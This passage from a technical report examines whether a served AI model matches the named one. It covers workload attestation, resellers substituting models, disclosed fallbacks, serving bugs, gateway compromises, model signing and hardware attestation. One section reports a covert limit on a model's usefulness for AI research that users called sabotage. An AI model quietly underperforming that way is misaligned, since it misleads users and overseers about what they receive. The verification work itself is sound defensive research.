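For this to work, the entry has to use a digest, not a tag. A tag is a readable label, such as `review:1.4`, that the bank can move to another image. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation of a commercial workload identity product, warns that the reported tag can drift if someone pushes a new image under it. Practitioners sometimes confuse the two. In *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md*, Souto proposed a change to SPIRE's documentation, and a reviewer pointed out that the image selector in question should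 contain a digest, not a repository name and tag.

The container's file system also has to be read-only. An image digest describes the image the container started from, so it doesn't change if a program later overwrites a file inside the running container.

The service must load its weights only from the image. If the image contains model M but the launch command accepts any path, an operator could mount another model and change the path to load it instead. The image digest would still match. The bank would therefore need to fix the path in the program, prohibit mounted models and downloads, and disable adapters and reloading.

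Finally, the bank has to trust the machine and its administrators. Feldman and colleagues state this as an assumption of SPIRE's design, and Unit 42 showed that SPIRE can misidentify processes on a machine that an attacker fully controls.

A bank that runs one model on its own machines could meet all these conditions. The main drawback is the size of the image, because a new machine would have to download the whole model as part of it before starting the service. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. Keeping the weights separate, as in Red Hat's launch command, lets the bank update the server software and the model independently, but it also removes the protection.

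Some products can also check who signed an image. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* can verify the signature and make an SVID's issuance depend on it. This helps the bank exclude images from unknown publishers. But the bank's own build team might sign several images, each containing a different model, and all of them would pass a rule that checked only the signer.

Short-lived credentials don't solve the problem of a model changing after they are issued. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, published by the foundation that hosts both projects, lists among the projects' goals that every workload is "continuously verified for integrity". According to Feldman and colleagues, SPIRE examines a workload each time the workload makes a new call to the Workload API. But these checks detect a change only if it affects a selector. When the operator adds an adapter to a running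 service, the image digest stays the same, so SPIRE would find the same selectors each time.

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) puts evidence about the static image and evidence about the program's behaviour while it runs in separate layers. An image selector belongs to the static layer, so it can establish which image the service started from but not what the service has loaded since.

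The relying party may not see even a well-designed entry, because the selectors stay in SPIRE. A JWT-SVID that Unit 42 printed from its test cluster contains only four claims: the audience, the expiry time, the time of issue and the SPIFFE ID.

The loan system therefore receives `ns/prod/sa/review` whether or not the bank's entry requires the approved image. If an administrator removed the image selector to get a failed deployment working again, the loan system would still receive the same name. The bank might also register both the old and the new image under one name during an upgrade, and the name wouldn't identify which one had answered. The loan system has to rely on the bank's registration policy, which the loan system's team may be able to inspect but an outside customer usually can't.

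An issuer can close part of this gap by putting the evidence in the credential. SPIRL lets operators copy image attributes into custom JWT claims, so the loan system could receive the image digest along with the name. The loan system would still need a trustworthy record that the digest belongs to an image containing M, and it would have to trust that the service had loaded nothing else.

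## Does the served model differ from the named model in practice?

The served model has differed from the named model in documented cases, though nobody has measured how often this happens across the market. Auditors have found resellers that appeared to serve a different model from the one they advertised. Anthropic openly answers some requests for one Claude model with another. Faults in serving software have also degraded answers that probably came from the right weights, and companies routinely replace the models inside their own applications. A weights digest would detect only some of these changes.

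### Resellers that advertise one model and seem to serve another

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so Gao and colleagues could run their own copies and test whether each endpoint's answers came from the same distribution as the answers from those copies. The answers from 11 endpoints came from a different distribution.

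This doesn't mean that 11 endpoints had swapped the model, because quantisation and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) also change the distribution.

OpenAI and Google keep their weights secret, so an auditor has to compare a reseller's answers with those from the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for what they call shadow APIs. These services sell indirect access to closed models, including in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without disclosing where the answers come from. The term excludes documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and routing platforms such as OpenRouter.

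Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called a language model API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for the same addresses, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular services, which they label A, E and H, on eight models each. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model with the closest answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest model was not the advertised one. Three others matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

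| Advertised model | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | As advertised, but distant | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised, but distant | As advertised | As advertised |
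| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As advertised, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

False alarms are unlikely to explain most of these mismatches. LLMmap identified the right model at all eight official endpoints. In a test where the team knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the named model, a rate that would produce fewer than one false alarm on average among 24 endpoints. The team also applied the distribution test from Gao and colleagues, which found differences from the official service at 11 of the 24 endpoints on competition mathematics and at 16 on graduate-level science questions.

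The fingerprints are weaker evidence of which model replaced the advertised one. Services A and E both offered GPT-5, and the closest match for both was GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A small model should do much worse. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at service H, it scored 3% on the same problems, against 14% for the official GPT-4o-mini. LLMmap can only match a service to models on its list, so the real substitute for GPT-5 may have been a model that isn't on it. The services may also have used different models for the fingerprinting and the mathematics.

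Only four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a small open model. Four others pointed to a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The remaining three involved DeepSeek models. One pointed to an earlier version of DeepSeek-Chat, and in the other two the service seemed to have answered in non-thinking mode when the customer had asked for thinking mode. DeepSeek has offered both modes from one set of weights since V3.1, so a weights digest might have matched in those two cases.

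Paying more didn't help customers avoid the problem. Service A charged the official price for GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and both endpoints failed the fingerprint test. Across all 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the operators' intent. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source software for pooling and reselling access to models, so a reseller may not know which model its supplier uses.

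### Fallbacks that the developer discloses

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards would block responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that in most cases Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, would answer instead (Fortune, 2026). Constellation Research quotes Anthropic telling users that they would see a notice of the switch and a label on the response naming the model that had answered.

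Anthropic initially treated AI research differently from other categories of request by covertly limiting Fable 5's usefulness for it (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". On 11 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about developing frontier language models would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. It apologised for having "made the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026).

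Accounts differ on what the hidden safeguard did. One page on the Tech Jacks Solutions site describes a silent reduction in Fable 5's effectiveness, and another describes a silent switch to Opus 4.8. Only a switch would be model substitution. If Anthropic had weakened Fable 5's answers in some other way, the weights might have stayed the same, in which case their digest would still have matched.

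Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the current rules, which also cover Fable 5.1. Automated classifiers check every request, along with files, search results and anything else the model reads. Blocked requests about biology and chemistry may go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. If a user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. API customers have to configure a fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and no substitute answer.

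A disclosed switch between models can still be easy to overlook when software collects the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this happening to people testing Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered.

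A weights digest for each server wouldn't solve this problem, because both models are genuine and Anthropic runs both on purpose. The customer needs to know which one answered a particular request, so the evidence has to come with the answer.

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, and offers it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If the two products use identical weights, a digest of the weights can't distinguish them, even though Mythos 5 will help with requests that Fable 5 blocks.

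### Right weights, wrong answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse.

A routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, starting on 5 August, to servers configured for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The error was less common on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

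On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

On the same day, Anthropic deployed new code for selecting each token, which exposed a compiler bug. The bug sometimes caused a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

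A weights digest would not have revealed the corrupted characters or the compiler bug, because both came from the software that runs the model and selects its output. The routing error is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't state whether the long-context servers held the same weights as the others. If they did, only the configuration would have differed. The bank's digest covers M's configuration file, so it could reveal a context setting changed in that file, but not one changed through a launch argument.

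Testing the answers is better suited to catching faults like these, but Anthropic's own tests missed them at first. The company says this was because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them against its internal records.

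Zhang and colleagues found that all three shadow APIs matched Gemini 2.5 Flash when they advertised it. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official model scored 84% and the shadow versions averaged 37%. They suspect the services had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to cut costs. If so, the services were running the right weights but selling a much worse product.

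### Companies replace their own models

In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said that within the previous year their company had put a different model into an AI system already in use and left the rest of the application in place (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*).

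These replacements are deliberate. Among respondents whose companies had swapped a model, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% described it as almost effortless. The team that owns an application would therefore usually know about the change, but other systems that rely on the application might not, because its credential would look the same.

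They would have reason to care, because 45% of the respondents whose companies had swapped a model said either that performance had dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they had returned to the original model. That 45% is about a fifth of everyone surveyed (0.47 × 0.45 ≈ 0.21). The other 55% said the new model performed as well as the old one or better. Returning to the original model also changes the model a second time under the same workload name.

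Teams that use gateways can switch models especially fast. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that connects applications to many model providers. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports Vercel's finding that more than half of language model requests went to models less than two months old. Within a month of a model's peak use, three out of four teams that had used it had moved to another. Clubic cautions that Vercel's customers don't represent the whole market and that easy switching is the gateway's main attraction.

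Developers also replace the model behind a name. `gpt-5-2025-08-07` refers to a dated version, but DeepSeek moves the name `deepseek-chat` to newer versions as it releases them. One of the mismatches at service A may therefore be innocent. DeepSeek-Chat looked like an earlier DeepSeek model there, possibly because the service or its supplier had not switched to the newer version.

### Attacks on gateways

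An attacker who took over a gateway could also change the model. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, was compromised on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) recounts that the attack began in May, when the company mistakenly published a file containing a master key in a public code repository. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. The attacker eventually used stolen GitHub tokens to publish a malicious version of the software.

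Wiz, a cloud security company, estimates that users downloaded this version about 49,000 times. The malware collected cloud logins, API keys and other secrets. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the malware tried to extract stored credentials and model settings from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

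Published accounts of the incident report stolen credentials but no model swaps. The incident does show that attackers target gateways and can gain the access needed to swap models. The malware also loaded tools for running code remotely, and someone who can run code on a gateway can often change its routing rules.

Movable container tags such as `latest` made the exposure worse because the Docker images they pointed to contained the malicious version for more than two and a half hours. A deployment that specified an earlier image by its digest would have kept running the safe version.

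Researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw in LiteLLM that was closer to model substitution. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports that the flaw let an attacker redirect a gateway's requests to another server and capture the API keys. That server could have answered with any model. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, and Cybernews does not mention anyone exploiting it.

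### How often does it happen?

These figures don't give the probability that a particular endpoint is serving the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues chose three popular shadow APIs and explicitly decline to generalise to the other 14. Their 24 endpoints aren't independent samples, because each service runs eight of them. Service A failed the fingerprint test on five models, H on four and E on two. The 46% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about other resellers and no evidence about documented channels such as Azure OpenAI. Gao and colleagues tested a more conventional group of providers, but their figure of 11 in 31 includes any change large enough to alter the answers.

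The rates also count different things. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, yet it eventually reached about 30% of Claude Code users. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, with every request independent, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one error:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^45 ≈ 0.30

The errors were actually spread less evenly, because the error rate rose in late August and a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. But the example shows why a small share of requests can affect a large share of customers. For Fable 5, Tech Jacks Solutions cites Anthropic's estimate that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a 2% rate in benchmark tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.8% either, because a session can contain many requests.

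VentureBeat's 47% is a share of companies, and a company with 50 AI systems would count if it had replaced the model in just one. The bank therefore can't use the figure as the yearly chance that the model in its review service will change. The survey questions that Marshall describes also don't cover whether companies told the users of their applications about the replacement.

There is even less evidence about undisclosed changes at the official services. Zhang and colleagues use the official endpoints as their standard of comparison, so their method can't detect a substitution by OpenAI or Google. An outsider could test whether an official endpoint's answers change over time, but couldn't confirm without the weights that the original answers came from the named model. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that such substitutions are rare. The bank can get better evidence about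 its own review service by recording the weights digest at every model load and counting the changes.

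## Can signed files and attested hardware show which weights were loaded?

Signed files and attested hardware can together show which weights a server loaded, but only if the attested program checks the weights itself and can't load others later. A signature shows that the files match those a particular signer listed. Attestation shows which program a machine started. To conclude from either one which model is answering, the bank has to make further assumptions about its storage, its software and the company that made the chip.

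### What a signed model proves

A model usually consists of several files, and swapping any one of them can change the answers. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, therefore signs them as a set. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the paths and digests in a manifest, and signs the whole manifest. According to OpenSSF, the manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The manifest for M might contain these entries:

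```
config.json              sha256:41d0...
tokenizer.json           sha256:b7e3...
weights-1.safetensors    sha256:0c5a...
weights-2.safetensors    sha256:e892...
```

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how OMS packages this list. OMS writes the list as an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature together. A bundle in the format of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, wraps the envelope and adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature. The bundle is a separate file beside the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights.

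Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore's "keyless" method. With the last, the signer logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. The verifier needs to know which account to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address, though it still calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue so that customers can check what they download.

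According to the package documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the verifier checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed digests. If both steps succeed, the files are bit-for-bit identical to the ones the signer listed.

The verifier still has to decide whose signature to accept, because anyone can sign a tampered copy of M with their own key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats a signature as a party's claim that a model has a certain digest, and leaves each consumer to choose which parties to trust.

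Trusting the developer isn't enough either, because the developer may sign every model it releases. Someone who controls the bank's storage could replace M with an older version from the same developer, and the signature would still verify. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this attack and proposes that the policy also name the expected model and, where possible, its version.

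The bank recorded M's digest when it approved the model, so it can be stricter and require that exact digest, a practice called digest pinning. For a model with several files, the bank can pin a digest of the manifest. The developer's signature is more useful earlier, when the risk team first downloads M and has no digest of its own to compare it with.

### Where a server can check the files

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a model hub can verify a signature and display the result on the model's page, or users can verify it themselves after downloading. The hub's check covers only the hub's copy, but the bank needs to verify the copy that reaches its server, which may have passed through several storage systems after the hub's check.

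Kubernetes can perform such a check during admission control, before a pod starts. An admission controller reads the pod's description and can reject the pod if, for example, the description names an unapproved container image. If the description gives the image's digest, the machine's container software later fetches the image with that digest, so the controller's decision applies to the files that arrive.

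Weights are often downloaded separately from the container image. KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes, usually runs a helper program called the storage initializer to download the model when the pod starts. By then, the admission controller has already decided whether to admit the pod. The controller could have looked up the model's digest beforehand, but the files at the model's address might change before the download begins.

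Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, compared three delivery methods in July 2026. He used files of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes, the sizes of 16-bit models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The files held a tiny working model padded with random data. The table shows the median time until the first prediction at 140 gigabytes.

| Delivery method | What fetches the weights | Can admission control cover the files? | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
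|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model image in an extra container | Container software | Yes | 4,603 s | 15.8 s |
| Model image mounted as a volume | Container software | Yes | 4,586 s | 11.7 s |
| Object storage | Storage initializer | No | 2,319 s | 2,442 s |

All runs used one cloud machine with local storage, so the ratios matter more than the absolute times. The times also exclude loading a large model into a GPU.

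The bank can mount a model image as a volume instead of building M into the server's own image. M and the server software then have separate digests, and the bank can update one without rebuilding the other. Kubernetes mounts the model image read-only, and the feature has been stable since version 1.36. The first start takes about 76 minutes, compared with 39 minutes from object storage, because the container software writes the download to disk and unpacks it in a second pass. Later starts take 12 seconds because the machine keeps its copy.

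The bank would have to enforce M's digest at admission rather than through SPIRE, because the selectors that Unit 42 collected described the container's image, not the contents of mounted volumes. It would also need some custom configuration, since current admission tools don't look for images mounted as volumes by default.

### Checking between download and handoff

For models in object storage, Kliukovkin proposes that the storage initializer check the downloaded files before passing them to the model server. The initializer is the only KServe component that handles every downloaded byte, and KServe already uses it to decrypt protected models. It would compare the files with a pinned digest, check an OMS signature, or both. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July. Kliukovkin built one of the delivery methods he measured, but he has published his data and test programs.

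He tested whether hashing such large files would slow down a server's start:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash computed during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash computed after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download cost less than 0.1%, which is within the noise. Hashing afterwards added 53.4% for the largest files. The difference comes from the disk. The later check took an extra 1,186 seconds, which implies a reading speed of

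140 GB / 1,186 s ≈ 118 MB/s

This is close to the disk's limit of about 131 MB/s, so nearly all the extra time was spent rereading the files. A server with a faster disk would lose less time. The slowdown was smaller for the 14-gigabyte files because they fit in the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify signatures, which can involve contacting Sigstore's servers.

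In enforce mode, one of the proposal's two modes, the pod doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the verifier. The check has to be this strict because an attacker who can replace the model can usually delete the signature next to it. The same attacker could stop the service from starting by corrupting the files, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better outcome.

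In warn mode, the pod starts despite the failure, which KServe records as a status message, an event and a metric. If someone had replaced M, the replacement would be reviewing contracts before anyone had read the alert. Kliukovkin therefore says that warn mode provides no integrity guarantee. It is meant to give operators a limited period, before they switch to enforce mode, to find models that would fail.

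The bank keeps M on a shared disk, so its pods don't download anything. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that can verify a signed model on a shared volume, using a step that runs in selected pods before the server starts. Kliukovkin points out that the tool can't check a pinned digest. The bank could instead sign M with a key that it uses for no other model, so that only M would pass.

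### Why a verified file is not yet a verified running model

All of these checks examine files at one moment, and the server loads them at a later one. Let b(t) be the contents of M's files at time t, and let h be the approved digest. A successful check at time t₁ establishes

H(b(t₁)) = h

The server then opens the same path at time t₂ and loads b(t₂). The bank needs b(t₂) to equal b(t₁), but the check doesn't establish that. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

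In KServe, the verified files are stored on a volume that the pod's containers share, so another container or an administrator with access to the pod could change them. Kliukovkin reduces the risk by giving the model server read-only access, but this doesn't restrict the other containers. If only the server's container restarts, Kubernetes doesn't repeat the initial steps, so the server would reload the files without a new check.

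Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this gap with a small Qwen model. In a directory that allowed changes, they replaced the model's weights either before or after the check. The check caught the earlier replacement in all 24 processes. When they made the replacement after the check, the result depended on the loader:

- An ordinary loader verified the files and then let the inference software open them again by path. All 180 outputs changed.
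- A second loader read the files into memory, verified those bytes and passed the same bytes to the inference software. All 180 outputs stayed the same.

The result follows from how the two loaders work, so the number of trials matters little. Making the files read-only also fixed the problem. On a read-only image, all 24 attempts to write to the files failed, and the two loaders gave identical outputs in all 144 comparisons. The bank could use either remedy. Any slowdown at startup from the safer loader was too small for the experiment to measure reliably (a startup-time ratio of 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30).

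Even when the right bytes reach memory, the server may change them before computing, because some inference software can round weights to fewer bits while loading them. M's files would match their digest, but the service would be running a 4-bit copy, which is a different model under the bank's strict rule. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) gives the same warning about file hashes in general.

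The problem is clearer with adapters, because one setting can turn them off. In Li and colleagues' experiment, each adapted layer computes (W + λBA)x, which is the LoRA formula with a factor λ that sets how strongly the adapter acts. At the intended value, λ = 2, the outputs differed from the base model's in all 144 comparisons. With λ = 0, the adapter was still in memory and its files were correct, but every output matched the base model's. A digest of the adapter would be the same in both cases. The bank therefore has to fix the settings that control how the server uses M, as well as M's files.

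### How a machine proves what it started

The bank can enforce these rules on its own machines, but it then has to trust its administrators to report honestly. If it rented machines from a cloud company, it would also have to trust that company. Remote attestation replaces some of this trust with evidence that the hardware signs.

Li and colleagues built their service for three parties that don't fully trust one another. A cloud operator provides the machine, a model owner provides a private adapter, and a client provides the text to process. The service runs in a trusted execution environment based on Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain, from the operator's software. The owner and the client each check the service before sending it anything secret:

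1. **Measured start.** As the trust domain starts, the system hashes each component (the firmware, the kernel, the start-up settings and the application image) and adds the digest to a register. The rule is R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ digest), where ‖ means joining the two values. Software can add to a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A log lists the individual digests.
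2. **Signed quote.** The client sends a random number. The platform returns a signed quote that contains the register values and 64 bytes that the service supplies. The service derives these bytes from the random number, which shows that the quote is new, and from its TLS key, which ties the quote to the connection.
3. **Comparison with approved values.** The client checks the quote's signature against Intel's certificates and looks at whether the platform's security updates are current. It recomputes the registers from the log and compares the results with the values it has approved.
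4. **Release of secrets.** If everything matches, the client sends its text. The owner performs its own check over a separate connection before sending the key that decrypts the adapter.

The third step requires someone to have worked out the approved values in advance, normally by reviewing the source code, building the image and recording its measurements. Without those values, a valid quote shows only that some program is running on genuine hardware.

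Li and colleagues put the application, its libraries and the files it needs into one read-only image that the system measures at startup. The verifier uses the service's self-reported name only to look up the expected measurements. When they changed the program but kept its name, the verifier rejected it because the measurements had changed, and neither the key nor the client's text left its owner. Altering the start-up settings had the same result, while three unmodified starts passed. Two tampered starts are a small sample, but the outcome doesn't depend on chance because any change to the image changes its hash.

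The experiment also shows how policy can weaken the evidence. Intel's certificates listed the cloud platform as "OutOfDate", meaning it lacked current security updates. Li and colleagues checked six quotes under a strict policy, which rejected them all. To run their tests, they adopted a second policy that explicitly accepted this status. A bank that rents machines could face the same choice between rejecting its cloud company's hardware and accepting it without current updates.

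### Why measuring the server program is not enough

Suppose the bank ran vLLM in a trust domain and kept M on a disk outside the measured image. The quote would prove that the approved version of vLLM had started, and it would be much harder to forge than SPIRE's selectors. But like the selectors, it wouldn't show which model vLLM had loaded, because vLLM's measurement doesn't depend on the model. Measuring the launch arguments would show which path vLLM was given, but not which files were at that path.

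To conclude that M is loaded, the bank needs two premises:

- The machine is running program P.
- P can only load weights whose digest is h.

The quote supports the first premise. The second depends on P's code, and it is false for a general-purpose inference server. The bank can make it true by putting the weights in the measured image, so that different weights give a different measurement. The bank can also write the approved digest into P and have P reject any weights that don't match it.

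A more flexible program could accept any model but record what it loads. It would hash the weights before using them and add the digest to a register, such as the one TDX lets an application extend while running. A verifier would then find the model's digest in the log. The second premise becomes "P records the digest of everything it loads", which someone still has to confirm by reviewing the code.

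The service that Li and colleagues built checks each file's name and digest against an approved list, then uses the same bytes it verified. It stores the private adapter encrypted outside the trust domain and decrypts it inside. The encryption also protects the adapter's name and digest, so nobody can substitute another package unnoticed. The service then checks that the adapter has the right structure. The test adapter changes seven matrices in each of 28 layers and uses two small matrices for each change, so it should contain 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 small matrices. The service rejected all 36 altered structures the researchers tried.

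The program must also prevent later changes, which a measurement taken at startup would miss. The fixed version of the service accepts one model, refuses a second key that would replace it, and has no command for switching the adapter off. Li and colleagues needed versions that could switch loaders and adapters for their experiments, and they approved the measurements of those versions separately. A measurement identifies a program with all its functions but doesn't show which of them the operator is using.

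The table shows how two of these designs handle the changes that left the bank's credentials valid. Both designs assume that the bank has reviewed the program and verified its attestation.

| Change | Program that loads only M | Program that loads any model and reports its digest with each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced files, followed by a restart | The service refuses to start | A new digest appears |
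| Different weights loaded into the running service | The program has no function for this | A new digest appears, if the program hashes every load |
| Adapter added to the running service | The program has no function for this | The change appears only if the digest covers adapters |
| Alias pointed at another model on the same server | There is no other model on the server | The other model's digest appears |
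| Gateway sends requests to another backend | Visible only if the loan system checks the backend's attestation and not just the gateway's | The report is missing, or its key is not in the approved attestation |

The first design prevents most of the changes but requires a new measurement every time the bank approves a model. The second lets the bank change models without changing the program, but the loan system has to read the digest each time and decide whether to accept the answer.

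### Proposed formats for the evidence

To exchange such evidence, different companies need agreed names for its parts. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standard covers statements about a device and its software, but it defines no fields for AI models. Several authors have proposed such fields in individual drafts, which anyone can submit. The IETF has not adopted these drafts as standards.

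Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose two main fields for a model. `ai-model-id` is a name, and `ai-model-hash` is a digest of the weights and architecture together with the hash algorithm. A token about the bank's model might include:

```
ai_model_id:    urn:dev:bank.example:contract-review-m
ai_model_hash:  { alg: "SHA-256", hash: "7c1e..." }
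```

An agent that uses several models can list each one separately. The draft recommends hashing the stored model file rather than the numbers in memory, so rounding during loading would not change the hash.

The hash's usefulness as evidence depends on who reports it. Messous and colleagues intend it to come from a trusted component that has measured the agent, not from the agent. But in one of the draft's diagrams, the AI operator signs the part of the token that contains the hash. If the bank worries that the operator has swapped the model, that signature adds little unless the hardware's measurements support it. The draft recommends hardware-backed evidence where it is available but doesn't require it.

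For a closed model that an agent reaches over an API, the draft suggests including an `ai-model-id` that a verifier can match to a statement from the provider. The bank would then have a name for OpenAI's model and OpenAI's assurance that the name was correct, which is little more than it has now. The February version of the draft was due to expire on 27 August 2026.

The other main proposal, from Tsyrulnikov, is a receipt that a service in a trusted execution environment would sign for each request. It includes hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the machine's attestation document. It could help in cases like Anthropic's fallbacks, where the customer needs to know which of two genuine models gave a particular answer.

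Tsyrulnikov calls the receipt evidence and not a verdict. The signature shows that the service made certain statements, but a relying party has to find out separately whether they are true. The draft sorts the fields by what could confirm them:

| Field | What a relying party can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `model_id` and `model_version` | Nothing, since the operator chooses the text | Which weights the service used |
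| `model_hash` | Whether it equals a digest recorded earlier | Whether the service loaded those files |
| `request_hash` and `response_hash` | Whether they match the relying party's own copies | Whether the model produced that response from that request |
| Register values | Whether they match the machine's verified attestation document | Whether the measured software is acceptable |
| `security_mode` | Whether the service calls itself a test system | Whether a service that says "production" is secure |

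The `model_hash` row matters most to the bank, but a program could copy M's digest from the developer's website into every receipt while running another model. To rule this out, the bank has to verify the attestation document, confirm that the document contains the receipt's signing key, and know that the measured program hashes the files it loads. If the bank skipped the key check, an attacker could sign receipts on an ordinary computer and attach somebody else's valid attestation.

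The attestation document also usually dates from when the service started, so the receipt can show that an attested service signed the answer, but not that the hardware checked the service again at the time of signing.

Another field in the draft specifies how the service computed `model_hash`. One of its three options uses a manifest that can include the tokenizer and configuration, which fits the digest the bank recorded. The other two cover only the weight files.

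Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has written a demonstration implementation that performs the full set of checks only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On TDX and Google's Confidential Space, it treats receipts as signed logs, not as proof of where the model ran.

A third draft, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a signed record that links a rounded copy of a model to the original and states the rounding error in each layer. The bank could use this record to confirm that a 4-bit model came from M, though the risk team would still have to test how well the copy reads contracts. The draft also proposes a deployment record that joins the weights digest, the key that signs answers and the hardware's quote. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

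### What the hardware evidence still assumes

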